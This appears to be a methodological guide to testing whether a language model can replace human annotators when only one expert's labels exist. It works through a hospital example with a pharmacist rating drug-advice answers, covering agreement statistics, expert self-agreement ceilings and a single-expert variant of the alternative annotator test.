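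Rank correlations such as Spearman's are more lenient in another way, because they compare only the order of the grades. If the model graded every answer one point below the pharmacist, the correlation would be perfect, although the model would underrate every danger. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, annotators' ratings of similarity of meaning had a correlation of 0.45 but an alpha of 0.33.

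When an item can have several labels, a measure based on overlap works better than one that counts only identical sets as agreement. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) asked people to mark which of 20 techniques of social influence appeared in a dialogue. They calculated Krippendorff's alpha from the Jaccard distance, which is the number of labels only one of two annotators chose divided by the number either chose. If the pharmacist faults an answer for its dose and its missing warning, and the model faults only the dose, the distance is one half.

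When a task involves both dividing a text into passages and labelling them, the two parts need separate scores, because a combined score can hide a difference in agreement between them. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and assigned each segment one of seven functions in the story. When the expert repeated the exercise, kappa was between 0.47 and 0.73 for where segments began, but between 0.17 and 0.29 for the functions assigned to them.

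Free-text answers have no labels to match, and counting shared words is unreliable because "take these together" and "do not take these together" have most of their words in common. If possible, the hospital should turn the text into yes-or-no questions, such as whether it contains each necessary warning. Otherwise, an expert can compare two texts without knowing who wrote which. In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* (Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues, 2025), doctors chose between models' outputs this way, judging factuality, clinical relevance and conciseness separately. The company that ran the study had built two of the three models. The method is harder to use with a lone expert, who would probably recognise their own writing.

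### Why no fixed threshold settles the matter

Agreement of 80 per cent, or a kappa of 0.6, is not enough to approve a model, though many researchers use such rules. On the widely used Landis and Koch scale, set out in *Grade Group accuracy is improved by extensive prostate biopsy sampling*, a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 is fair, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial. *Climate-control ChatGPT for EFL writing and AI literacy*, a study of language learners, planned for a kappa of at least 0.70 and an ICC of at least 0.80.

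Fixing a target in advance stops researchers from lowering it once they have seen the results. But the hospital's sample is too small to show where its model falls on the scale. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the model's kappa of 0.55 runs from about 0.34 to 0.76, so the true value could be fair, moderate or substantial. And the program that marks everything safe would meet a target of 80 per cent agreement.

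The deeper problem is that the highest attainable score varies from task to task, which a larger sample would not fix. Elangovan and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. Suppose the reference label for each item is the majority view of a group of doctors, and any one doctor has a 60 per cent chance of sharing it. The chance that a doctor matches 80 or more labels out of 100 is then about 1 in 60,000. On a task where each doctor has a 90 per cent chance of sharing the majority view, the chance of reaching 80 is 99 per cent. An 80 per cent threshold would therefore reject nearly every doctor on the first task and almost none on the second.

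A test of the idea used 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled for nine findings. Three other radiologists matched the five 95 per cent of the time on average where the five agreed, but matched the majority only 63 per cent of the time where they split three to two. In spotting support devices, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 trailed the radiologists by more than 22 points of F1 on the unanimous images but slightly outscored them on the most contested ones, so pooling all the images would have hidden much of the models' weakness.

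With only one label per answer, the hospital cannot sort its answers this way. Elangovan and colleagues note that a single opinion leaves an item's degree of certainty unknown.

On some tasks, no judge can reach a conventional threshold such as 80 per cent. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) tested judgments of management research on a four-way choice, where guessing would score 25 per cent. Individual experts averaged 36.2 per cent and 11 leading models averaged 31.1 per cent. Models that the researchers trained specifically for the task did better than both, so the experts' score was not the limit of what was possible. Still, a threshold of 80 per cent would have ruled out every judge without showing which one to use.

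The variation is just as visible in specialist labelling. Tseng and colleagues gave six models the experts' written guidelines and 200 items from each of five datasets in finance, law and biomedicine. The table shows any single model's best result on each dataset.

| Task | Possible labels | Best accuracy against experts' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Finance: relation between two names in a company document | 22 | 73% |
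| Finance: whether a sentence points to looser or tighter monetary policy | 3 | 74% |
| Law: type of contract clause | 32 | 87% |
| Law: function of a passage in a court decision | 7 | 47.5% |
| Biomedicine: role of a passage in a research abstract | 5 | 84.5% |

The models did best on the task with the most labels, so the number of labels does not explain the pattern. Tseng and colleagues asked four models to reason step by step before answering, and the average score of all four fell. Two models built for longer reasoning, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, led on most tasks, but usually by too little to rule out chance. Tseng and colleagues conclude that models could not directly replace expert annotators. That was a fair conclusion about the models of early 2025, but it leaves open how much of each shortfall was due to the models themselves. The reference labels were ones on which the experts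 had reached consensus, and nobody measured how often another lawyer, working alone, would have matched them on court decisions.

Newer models have improved on professional work, again unevenly. *Xpertbench* (2026) grades longer pieces of expert work against a list of criteria. GPT-5.4 had the best score in finance, at 84.65 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the best in law, at 65.54 per cent. These scores cannot be compared with those of Tseng and colleagues because the tasks do not involve labelling. Even newer models have come out since.

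### Asking the expert twice

Without a second pharmacist, the hospital can only judge the model's agreement with the pharmacist against how well the pharmacist agrees with his or her own earlier labels. To measure this, the hospital draws 50 of the 100 test answers at random, and the pharmacist labels them again at least two weeks after the first round, in a new order and without seeing the old labels or the model's. Mixing in some fresh answers makes the repeats harder to recognise. The criteria must be the same in both rounds.

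Researchers seldom measure whether annotators agree with themselves. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched the main archive of papers on natural language processing and found that 56 of more than 80,000 reported self-agreement. Many of the papers had no need to report it, as they acknowledge, and the search dates from September 2022. More than half of the 56 came from one field, machine translation. Fifteen of the 56 gave too little detail to work out the delay between rounds, and most of the rest repeated items within the same session, when annotators could easily remember them.

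The same team then ran its own experiment, using 50 items from each of four existing datasets. The tasks were to judge whether a tweet was offensive, whether a text was positive or negative, whether one sentence followed from another, and whether a phrase referred to something. Thirty crowd-workers started, and 16 completed both rounds of all four tasks, two weeks apart. They repeated their own labels 74.2 per cent of the time, from 69.2 per cent for sentiment to 80.5 per cent for reference. Pairs of workers agreed 66.7 per cent of the time. Kappa, averaged over items, was 0.23 for self-agreement and 0.04 for agreement between workers.

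The workers differed little in consistency. The most consistent repeated 81.5 per cent of their labels and the least consistent 67.5 per cent. The 74.2 per cent figure is probably lower than it would be for an ordinary sample, because the researchers chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. They also caution that some workers may not have been paying attention.

Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, had found an almost identical average self-agreement, 74.5 per cent, when 22 people relabelled texts as hateful or not after two to eight weeks. Individuals ranged from 20 to 91.6 per cent. Agreement did not visibly decline after the second week, though the data were sparse. The paper cites a project in which experts labelled abusive language under closer supervision and reached a self-agreement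 kappa of 0.89, against 0.49 for these crowd-workers.

Experts can be much more consistent than crowd-workers, but not always. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, 751 pathologists on a training course judged on two days whether a tumour protein exceeded certain levels. In *Leveraging digital pathology to enhance breast cancer diagnosis in low-resource settings*, two pathologists in Uganda examined 100 specimens on glass slides and, two weeks later, on a screen. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) measures self-agreement without any extra work. Its author, the only annotator of a collection of medieval Latin documents, compared the grammatical labels given to stock phrases that recurred weeks or months apart.

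| | Delay | Self-agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Correction as Annotation*: grammar of stock phrases | Weeks or months | 99–100% |
| *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*: above or below the 1% level | Day 1 to day 2 | 95.9% (kappa 0.87) |
| The same, at the 50% level | Day 1 to day 2 | 91.4% (kappa 0.83) |
| *Leveraging digital pathology to enhance breast cancer diagnosis in low-resource settings*: diagnosis | Two weeks | Kappa 0.91 and 0.86 |
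| The same pathologists: cancer grade | Two weeks | Kappa 0.40 and 0.20 |
| Abercrombie and colleagues: four language tasks | Two weeks | 74.2% (kappa 0.23) |
| Shvets: function of a passage in a myth | Five weeks to ten months | Kappa 0.17–0.29 |

The conditions differ too much for a strict ranking. The Ugandan pathologists switched from glass slides to a screen between rounds, which may account for some of their inconsistency, and stock phrases are presumably the easiest text to label consistently, according to the Latin study. Even so, the two pathologists in Uganda were consistent about whether a specimen was cancerous but not about its grade, on the same specimens and after the same delay. Expertise evidently does not guarantee a particular level of self-agreement, so the hospital has to measure it for this pharmacist and this question.

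### The ceiling that self-agreement implies

Suppose the pharmacist gives the same label both times to 41 of the 50 answers, or 82 per cent. A model can agree with the pharmacist more often than that, because slips in both rounds affect the 82 per cent, while slips in only one round affect the comparison with the model. The hospital's model is therefore not suspiciously good at 86 per cent.

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) shows how to separate a person's settled view from their slips. It defines a person's "primary label" for an item as the one they would give most often if they labelled it many times, attentively and with no memory of earlier rounds. The pharmacist's primary label is their settled view, and any label that differs from it is a slip.

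Let *p* be the chance that a label matches the settled view. With two possible labels, the two rounds match if both give the settled view, which has probability *p*², or if both are slips, which has probability (1 − *p*)². If slips are independent and equally likely each time, then

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.82, which gives *p* = (1 + √(2 × 0.82 − 1)) / 2 = 0.90.

So each label has a 90 per cent chance of being the pharmacist's settled view. The pharmacist gives that view in both rounds for 81 per cent of answers, in neither round for 1 per cent, and in exactly one round for the remaining 18 per cent. A model that always gave the settled view would agree with one round of labels 90 per cent of the time. A model can therefore exceed the pharmacist's self-agreement by several percentage points without anything being wrong.

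The formula can also be used in reverse to estimate how often the model gives the settled view. If that share is *q* and the model's errors are unrelated to the pharmacist's slips, the model and the pharmacist should agree on 0.9*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*) of answers. Setting this equal to 0.86 gives *q* = 0.95. On these assumptions, the model differs from the settled view on 5 per cent of answers, and most of the 14 disagreements are the pharmacist's slips.

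The effect on the rare label is larger still. If one label in ten is a slip, whichever label is right, an expert whose settled view is "unsafe" for only 12.5 answers in 100 would be expected to give 20 "unsafe" labels. About 11 of those would match the settled view, and about 9 would be slips on safe answers. A model that always gave the settled view would then have a sensitivity of 56 per cent against this round and a kappa of 0.64, too low to meet a required kappa of 0.70. Compared with those figures, the hospital's model, with 60 per cent and 0.55, looks much less disappointing.

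The hospital can check how consistently the pharmacist applies the rare label, "unsafe", by comparing the two rounds. Suppose the pharmacist marked 10 of the 50 answers unsafe in the first round and only 6 of those unsafe again, while 5 of the other 40 changed from safe to unsafe. That gives the same 41 matches, but the pharmacist's kappa with the earlier round is 0.46, below the model's 0.55. The pharmacist's own repeat labels would fail a rule that required a kappa of 0.6.

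### When the assumptions fail

The least realistic assumption is that every answer is equally prone to slips. Pharmacists would probably waver less over a notorious drug combination than over whether one is "safe with monitoring". Take an extreme case in which the pharmacist never slips on 64 per cent of answers and in effect tosses a coin on the other 36 per cent. Self-agreement is again 82 per cent (64 plus half of 36), but a model can now be expected to match at most 82 per cent of one round's labels, because it can match only half of the coin-toss answers on average. Any mixture of this case and equal slips gives a ceiling between 82 and 90 per cent, so 90 per cent is the most generous estimate of the ceiling from the pharmacist's 41 matches.

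Gordon and colleagues deal with uneven slips by grouping items according to how much annotators disagreed about them and estimating a slip rate for each group. On a well-known dataset of toxic comments, the average slip rate was about 12 per cent. This grouping requires more than one annotator. With a single expert, the pharmacist could instead mark each answer "sure" or "unsure" in the first round, and the hospital could calculate self-agreement for each group.

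Remembering earlier labels raises the pharmacist's measured self-agreement. If the pharmacist remembers the old label for 30 per cent of the repeats and gives it again, a true self-agreement of 82 per cent will be measured as 87 per cent, and the estimate of *p* will rise from 0.90 to 0.93. The hospital would then set the ceiling too high and attribute some of the pharmacist's slips to the model. People are most likely to remember striking cases, so a two-week delay that is long enough for crowd-workers reading tweets may be too short for a pharmacist who remembers the answer about warfarin.

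A long delay between rounds also causes a problem, because experts learn. The 25 annotators in the study by Markiewicz and colleagues labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others, then the original 30 again, and many of their annotations changed. The experts named 2.28 possible consequences per dialogue in the first round and 3.27 in the second, while the non-experts barely changed, so some of the experts' inconsistency was probably an improvement. If the pharmacist adopts a stricter view of monitoring between rounds, the changed labels will look like mistakes even though each round was consistent, and the calculated ceiling will be too low for a model that follows the original rule.

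If a model scores well above the ceiling, the hospital has something to investigate. The cause could be luck, a change of criteria, the influence of the model's labels on the pharmacist's, or a prompt tuned on the test answers. The hospital cannot use repeats to detect a mistaken belief that the pharmacist holds in both rounds.

Finally, 50 repeats are too few to estimate *p* precisely. The 95 per cent interval around 41 out of 50 runs from 69 to 90 per cent, which puts *p* between 0.81 and 0.95 even if every assumption holds. The estimate of *q*, the rate at which the model gives the settled view, is just as imprecise. If *p* is 0.95, the estimate falls from 95 per cent to 90, and if *p* is 0.81, the model could reach 86 per cent agreement only by chance, whatever the value of *q*. Relabelling all 100 answers, with the same rate of matches, would narrow the range for *p* to between 0.84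 and 0.94. The hospital can say that its model's agreement is compatible with the pharmacist's own consistency, but not how much the model could still improve.

The repeats also provide a cleaner measure of how well the model has learned the pharmacist's criteria, which is its agreement on the 41 answers that the pharmacist labelled the same way both times. Assuming equal slips, about 99 per cent of those labels are the pharmacist's settled view. This measure should appear beside the figure for all the answers, not replace it. Gordon and colleagues object to dropping contested items from a test because such items will still come up in use, and the nine answers on which the pharmacist changed his or her mind are probably the kind on which the hospital most needs help.

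## Comparing the model with non-experts

If the model doesn't label the other 5,000 answers, somebody less qualified than the pharmacist, perhaps a pharmacy trainee, will have to. To choose between the model and that person, the hospital has to test claim (b) from the earlier list. The alternative annotator test (alt-test) has a variant for this purpose, which changes only one formula of the ordinary test.

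### How the ordinary test works

The ordinary alt-test leaves out each annotator in turn and compares that person's label, *h*, and the model's label, *f*, with the remaining annotators' labels.

1. Give the model and the omitted person a score *S* on every item. For categories, *S* is the share of the remaining annotators who chose the same label. For numerical ratings, *S*(*f*) = −√(mean of (*f* − *k*)²), where *k* runs over the remaining annotators' ratings and the minus sign makes higher scores better. For free text, *S* is the average similarity to the remaining annotators' texts on some automatic measure.
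2. Record who did at least as well as the other. Wᶠ is 1 if *S*(*f*) ≥ *S*(*h*) and 0 otherwise. Wʰ is 1 if *S*(*h*) ≥ *S*(*f*) and 0 otherwise. On a tie, both are 1.
3. Average Wᶠ and Wʰ over the *n* items. The results, ρᶠ and ρʰ, are the "advantage probabilities" of the model and the person.
4. Test whether ρᶠ > ρʰ − ε. The margin ε is a handicap for the person, because human labels cost more. For each item let *d* = Wʰ − Wᶠ, and let *d̄* and *s* be the mean and standard deviation of *d*. A paired t-test uses *t* = (*d̄* − ε) / (*s*/√*n*), and a strongly negative *t* favours the model. With fewer than 30 items, a Wilcoxon signed-rank test should replace it.
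5. Correct for having run several tests. Sort the *m* p-values, one per person, from smallest to largest. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure compares the *i*-th smallest with (*i*/*m*) × 0.05 / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*). Find the largest *i* whose p-value is no higher than its threshold. The model wins against that person and everyone with a smaller p-value.
6. Divide the number of wins by *m* to get the winning rate, ω. The model passes if ω ≥ 0.5, though Calderon and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold where the stakes are high.

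Step 5 includes a correction because a model compared with several people has several chances to win by luck. The correction limits the expected share of false wins among all wins to 5 per cent, even when the comparisons depend on one another, as these do because they use the same labels.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. Within the dataset of skin lesion photographs, every model passed on questions of colour, but the models struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. If the pharmacist judged dosage and missing warnings separately, the hospital should test the model on each separately.

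### The single-expert variant

The variant replaces the remaining annotators with the expert. Write *e* for the expert's label. The scores become

- for categories, *S*(*f*) = 1 if *f* = *e*, and 0 otherwise
- for numerical ratings, *S*(*f*) = −|*f* − *e*|
- for free text, *S*(*f*) = sim(*f*, *e*), the similarity of the two texts.

The scores for each non-expert use the same formulas with *h* in place of *f*. Steps 2 to 6 are the same, with one comparison for each non-expert. The trainees must label the same 100 test answers as the pharmacist and the model, without seeing anyone else's labels.

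For categories, this elaborate procedure turns out to be a simple comparison. Each item can have one of four outcomes.

| Who matches the expert | Wᶠ | Wʰ | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the model | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Only the non-expert | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 0 |

So *d̄* is the share of items that only the non-expert got right, minus the share that only the model got right. Adding the items that both got right to each share leaves the difference unchanged. Therefore

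*d̄* = (non-expert's agreement with the expert) − (model's agreement with the expert).

The t-test then checks whether the model's agreement with the expert is less than ε below the non-expert's. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test and use it to show that a cheaper or gentler treatment is at most a stated amount worse than the standard one. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a related test for tasks with several annotators per item, also describes the alt-test as a non-inferiority test.

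This equivalence makes the margin much easier to interpret, though Calderon and colleagues do not state it for a single expert. An ε of 0.1 is ten percentage points of agreement with the pharmacist, or 500 extra labels that the pharmacist would dispute over 5,000 answers.

The advantage probability is easier to misread. Calderon and colleagues describe it as the probability that the model's label is as good as or better than a person's, which is literally correct. But the model gets credit for items that both got wrong, so

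ρᶠ = (model's agreement with the expert) + (share of items that both got wrong).

If a model and a trainee both contradicted the pharmacist on every answer, each would have an advantage probability of 1. These joint errors cancel in *d̄*, so they do not affect whether the model passes, but they do affect the average of ρᶠ over all annotators, which Calderon and colleagues recommend for choosing between models. A hospital with one expert should publish the plain rates of agreement with that expert alongside that average.

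### Three trainees

Suppose that three trainees, A, B and C, label the 100 test answers. The model matches the pharmacist on 86, as before.

| | Trainee A | Trainee B | Trainee C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both match the pharmacist | 68 | 78 | 82 |
| Only the model matches | 18 | 8 | 4 |
| Only the trainee matches | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Neither matches | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Trainee's agreement | 76% | 88% | 94% |
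| *d̄* | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Model's advantage probability, ρᶠ | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| *t* at ε = 0.1 | −3.98 | −1.88 | −0.51 |
| p-value at ε = 0.1 | below 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.31 |

For trainee B, the standard deviation of *d* is 0.426, so *s*/√*n* is 0.0426 and *t* = (0.02 − 0.1)/0.0426 = −1.88. Trainee C beat the model by eight points, even though the model's advantage probability of 0.88 against C looks like a comfortable lead.

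With three comparisons, the Benjamini–Yekutieli thresholds are about 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. Only the p-value for trainee A is low enough, so ω is 1/3 and the model fails. Without the correction, the p-value of 0.032 would also count as a win because it is below 0.05, so ω would be 2/3 and the model would pass.

The model would also have passed under a milder correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. This procedure does not divide the thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, so they become 0.017, 0.033 and 0.05, and trainee B's p-value of 0.032 is just below the second. The procedure is valid when the comparisons are independent or positively related in a certain way. The latter is plausible here because the same model's errors enter all three comparisons. A hospital could defend either procedure, provided that it chose before seeing the p-values.

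The margin matters even more than the correction. The table below keeps the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction and changes only ε.

| ε | Trainees the model wins against | ω | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 | Fail |
| 0.1 | A | 1/3 | Fail |
| 0.15 | A and B | 2/3 | Pass |
| 0.2 | A, B and C | 1 | Pass |

The same 300 trainee labels can produce every possible winning rate from 0 to 1. At ε = 0.2, the model beats trainee C (p = 0.0015), although C agrees with the pharmacist on eight more answers per hundred than the model does. If that gap held for the remaining 5,000 answers, choosing the model over C would add about 400 labels that the pharmacist would dispute.

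Confidence intervals for the differences are more informative than wins and losses because readers can apply whatever margin they think reasonable. Trainee A's agreement is between 20 points lower than the model's and about equal to it, B's is between 6 points lower and 10 points higher, and C's is between about equal and 16 points higher.

The winning rate also counts each trainee equally, which may not suit the hospital's decision. The three trainees average 86 per cent, the same as the model, so a trainee picked at random would do about as well. That would favour the model, which is cheaper. But if C is available for the whole job, the hospital should compare the model with C alone, after checking C on some fresh answers. C's 94 per cent is the best of three results on one sample and may be partly luck, just as the best of several prompts tends to look better than it is.

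Another option is to take a majority vote of all three trainees, which the winning rate does not consider. If their mistakes were independent, the majority would match the pharmacist on about 95 per cent of answers, but this would take three times the labour of using one trainee.

### Choosing the margin

As a rule of thumb, Calderon and colleagues recommend an ε of 0.2 when the human annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled, such as students or trained workers, and 0.1 when they are crowd-workers. They use a larger ε for experts because a model saves more when it replaces expensive people. They also advise a smaller ε when annotators are unreliable.

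The single-expert variant involves both an expert and non-experts, and the appendix that describes it does not say whose type determines ε. The trainees' type should count, which gives 0.15, because the margin is supposed to reflect what the model saves, and the model would save the hospital the trainees' time. The pharmacist labels the same 100 answers and none of the rest, whichever option wins. One could still argue for 0.2 because the reference labels come from an expert. In the example, the model passes at either value, with a winning rate of 2/3 at 0.15 and 1 at 0.2.

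Calderon and colleagues based both recommended values of ε on how four models performed as ε varied, not on how many wrong labels a user could tolerate. The models passed on nearly every dataset when ε was above 0.3 and failed on nearly every one when it was below 0.05, so the recommended values lie in between. The choice of ε makes a difference in that range, but a value that separates models on restaurant reviews may be too lenient for drug safety. Calderon and colleagues accept any value that a researcher can justify, and list the consequences of mistakes among the grounds for choosing one.

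The hospital could instead choose ε by looking at its consequences. Trainee C disagrees with the pharmacist on 6 per cent of answers. With an ε of 0.2, the hospital would accept a model that disagrees on up to 26 per cent, more than four times as many. Omar and colleagues avoid this by making the margin proportional to how much the people disagree, and by default they allow only a tenth more disagreement. For trainee C, that would be 0.6 of a percentage point. Their formula applies to agreement within a panel and does not carry over directly, but the hospital can still apply the principle that a smaller loss should count as negligible when the person is better.

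A strict margin takes many more labels. Suppose the model and a trainee are in truth equally good, and exactly one of them matches the expert on a share *D* of items. To have a four-in-five chance of a win before any correction, the hospital needs about

*n* = 6.2 × *D* / ε²

labels from the pharmacist. With *D* at 0.18, as for trainee B, that is 28 answers for an ε of 0.2, about 110 for 0.1, about 450 for 0.05 and about 2,800 for 0.02. A hundred answers can therefore rule out a large loss but not a loss of two or three points. The hospital cannot fix this by picking a larger ε, since that only changes what it calls a pass.

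A clearly better model can pass without a margin. *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark built from law exams, set ε to 0 when it tested an ensemble of models that graded open-ended answers. Three legal experts had graded the same 50 answers. Compared with each expert in turn, the ensemble came closer to the average of the other two on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers, which gave it a winning rate of 1. This was the ordinary test, so part of the advantage may come from combining several models, which smooths out individual quirks that would remain in one person's grades.

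### When one label is rare

The plain test gives every answer the same weight, so its result depends mostly on the safe answers. Suppose trainee A's 76 matches are on 12 of the 20 unsafe answers and 64 of the 80 safe ones. The program that marks everything safe matches the pharmacist on 80. The program alone matches on 16 answers and the trainee alone on 12, so at ε = 0.1 the program wins with a p-value of 0.005.

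Calderon and colleagues saw something similar with a real model. In one of their datasets, people rated how consistent a summary was with its source and gave the top score, 5, in 89 per cent of cases. Mistral 7B, one of the weakest models in the study, also gave mostly fives and passed with an advantage probability of 0.87. The other models gave a 5 only about 30 per cent of the time, and their advantage probabilities were around 0.45. Over the whole dataset, Mistral's ratings correlated only 0.12 with people's.

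Their remedy is to weight each item by the inverse of how common its reference label is. With a single expert, an item that the expert labelled *y* gets the weight

π = *n* / (number of items the expert labelled *y*).

The weighted advantage probability is Σπ*W*/Σπ, and the weighted mean difference *d̄* is Σπ*d*/Σπ. The t-test becomes

*t* = (*d̄* − ε) / (*s*/√*n*′), with *s*² = Σπ(*d* − *d̄*)²/Σπ and *n*′ = (Σπ)²/Σπ².

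The effective sample size *n*′ is smaller than *n* whenever the weights differ. The steps after the t-test do not change.

In the hospital's sample, each unsafe answer has a weight of 100/20 = 5 and each safe answer a weight of 100/80 = 1.25, so the two groups have equal total weight. The weighted *d̄* is therefore the difference in balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. On this measure, the program that marks everything safe scores 50 per cent and trainee A scores 70 per cent.

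The weights also change the result for the hospital's real model. Its balanced accuracy is 76 per cent, the average of 60 and 92.5 per cent. Suppose trainee B caught 17 of the 20 unsafe answers and cleared 71 of the 80 safe ones, for a balanced accuracy of 87 per cent.

| | Trainee B ahead by | Effective sample | p-value at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain test | 2 points | 100 | below 0.001 |
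| Weighted test | 10.6 points | 64 | about 0.06 |

The weighted p-value assumes that, among the unsafe answers, the trainee alone was right on six and the model alone on one. The two were nearly even before, but the trainee now has a clear lead, and the model no longer wins even with the widest recommended margin.

With these weights, an unsafe answer counts four times as much as a safe one only because safe answers are four times as common. If the two were equally common, they would count the same, even though missing an unsafe answer would be as dangerous as it is now. A hospital that considers a missed danger twenty times as bad as a false alarm should put that ratio into the weights or run a separate comparison on the unsafe answers. With only 20 unsafe answers, a separate comparison would be very imprecise.

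### Scores and free text

For numerical ratings, *d̄* is the share of items on which the non-expert was closer to the expert minus the share on which the model was closer, rather than a difference in agreement. It doesn't measure how much closer either one was. Suppose the pharmacist grades danger from 0 to 3. On ten answers, the trainee gives the pharmacist's grade and the model is wrong by three. On another ten, the model gives the pharmacist's grade and the trainee is wrong by one. If they tie on the rest, *d̄* is zero and the test treats them as equal, although the model made three times as much total error and confused harmless answers with life-threatening ones. To account for the size of the errors, the hospital can run the same t-test on the difference between the two absolute errors, with the margin expressed in grades.

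Free text has the opposite problem. Ties almost never happen, so almost every item counts fully for either the model or the non-expert, which makes *d* as variable as it can be. With 100 items and one non-expert, the model must be closer to the expert on at least 54 items to win at ε = 0.1, and on at least 49 at ε = 0.2.

The result also depends on the similarity measure. Calderon and colleagues used a dataset in which crowd-workers described what abstract shapes made from puzzle pieces looked like, and measured similarity with four programs that turn sentences into numbers. On the same descriptions, Gemini 1.5 Flash had winning rates of 0.66, 0.62, 0.42 and 0.32, so it passed with two programs and failed with the other two. For drug advice, it is safer to have the pharmacist compare the texts.

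### Which non-experts to recruit

A model can win easily if the people it is compared with are bad enough at the task. If the hospital recruited three members of the public who each matched the pharmacist on 70 answers, the model would probably beat all of them even with ε at 0, and so would a person who marked everything safe. Calderon and colleagues warn about this for both versions of their test and say the procedure cannot fully prevent it. They ask researchers to describe the annotators in detail and publish their labels so readers can judge whether the comparison was serious.

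In the replications by Nakamura and colleagues, current models agreed with three doctoral students about as well as the students agreed with one another. The study also recruited 165 crowd-workers, who each classified 20 texts from one of the political science studies. Half were texts on which the models agreed most, and half were texts on which they agreed least. The crowd-workers agreed with the doctoral students consistently less than the models did. A researcher would therefore have concluded that a model did better than people if the comparison was with the crowd-workers, but only about as well if it was with another doctoral student.

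The hospital should therefore recruit the people who would do the work if the model did not, and treat them as it would for the real job. If the model's prompt includes the pharmacist's critiques, the trainees should read those too, and practise on the development answers. They should have the same reference material and a normal workload. They must also work without a chatbot, or the comparison will be between two models. To prevent this, Nakamura and colleagues stopped their crowd-workers from copying and pasting.

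Trainees who learned from this pharmacist have a different advantage, because they may repeat the pharmacist's mistakes, which the test counts as correct.

The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction allows for several human opponents but not for several models or prompts, so the hospital still has to choose one model and one prompt beforehand. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of automatically scoring student responses, used the ordinary alt-test on 103 scoring criteria and reports that at least one combination of model and prompt passed on 90 of them. This shows that a suitable combination probably exists for most criteria. It is weaker evidence that a combination that passed would pass again on new responses, because when many combinations are tested, some will pass by luck.

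### Evidence from experts, lay people and models

Calderon and colleagues give formulas for the single-expert variant but ran no experiment with it. The later studies of law exams and student responses used the ordinary test, and published uses of the variant seem to be rare or nonexistent. Two studies collected labels from experts, non-experts and models on the same items, but neither ran the test.

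For *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) recruited ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. In each field, the experts read 25 requests for advice, each with one answer from GPT-4o and one from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and chose the better answer. GPT-4 did the same task, once with an ordinary prompt and once with instructions to act as an expert in the field. Ten lay people per field, recruited online, then did the task as well.

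| Agreement on which answer was better | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| Experts with the model | 64% | 60% |
| Experts with the model acting as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| Lay people with the model | 80% | 80% |
| Lay people with the model acting as an expert | 76% | 76% |

The model agreed more with lay people than with experts. Szymanski and colleagues suggest this is because developers had trained it mainly on lay people's preferences. The reasons people gave for their choices partly fit this explanation. Experts objected to outdated dietary claims and to an answer that offered a diagnosis based on a few vague symptoms. The model often overlooked such problems and tended to prefer the more detailed answer, whereas experts worried that too much detail would overwhelm a client.

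The table does not include the agreement between lay people and experts, which is required for the single-expert test. It therefore does not show that a hospital might as well use lay people as the model, or that the model is at least no worse than they are. The other figures only limit the range of the missing one. In dietetics, lay people differed from the model on 20 per cent of choices and experts differed from it on 36 per cent. With two options per choice, lay people and experts must have differed on between 16 and 56 per cent, and so agreed on between 44 and 84 per cent. The same calculation for mental health gives 40 to 80 per cent. The model's agreement with experts, 64 per cent in dietetics and 60 per cent in mental health, is in the middle of these ranges, so the lay people may have been much closer to the experts than the model was, or much further away.

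The sample is also small. Every percentage involving the model is a multiple of 4, which suggests that each is a count out of 25. If so, telling the model to act as an expert changed its agreement with the experts by one pair of answers per field. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models are far stronger, so the levels of agreement are out of date. The study is still useful mainly as a warning against measuring agreement with lay people instead of agreement with experts.

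*Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* comes closer to the comparison the hospital needs. One senior researcher in linguistics labelled 440 sentences from TED talks. Twenty-four linguistics students also labelled the talks after a semester's practice, with two students assigned to each talk. Three open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families did the same task. They all first decided whether a sentence expressed an evaluation and, if it did, labelled it as Affect (a feeling), Judgement (an assessment of someone's behaviour or character) or Appreciation (an assessment of a thing). The table gives average values of Krippendorff's alpha.

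| | Evaluation or not | Affect | Judgement | Appreciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The students with each other | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| The students and the expert together | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Qwen and the expert | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Llama and the expert | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Mistral and the expert | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

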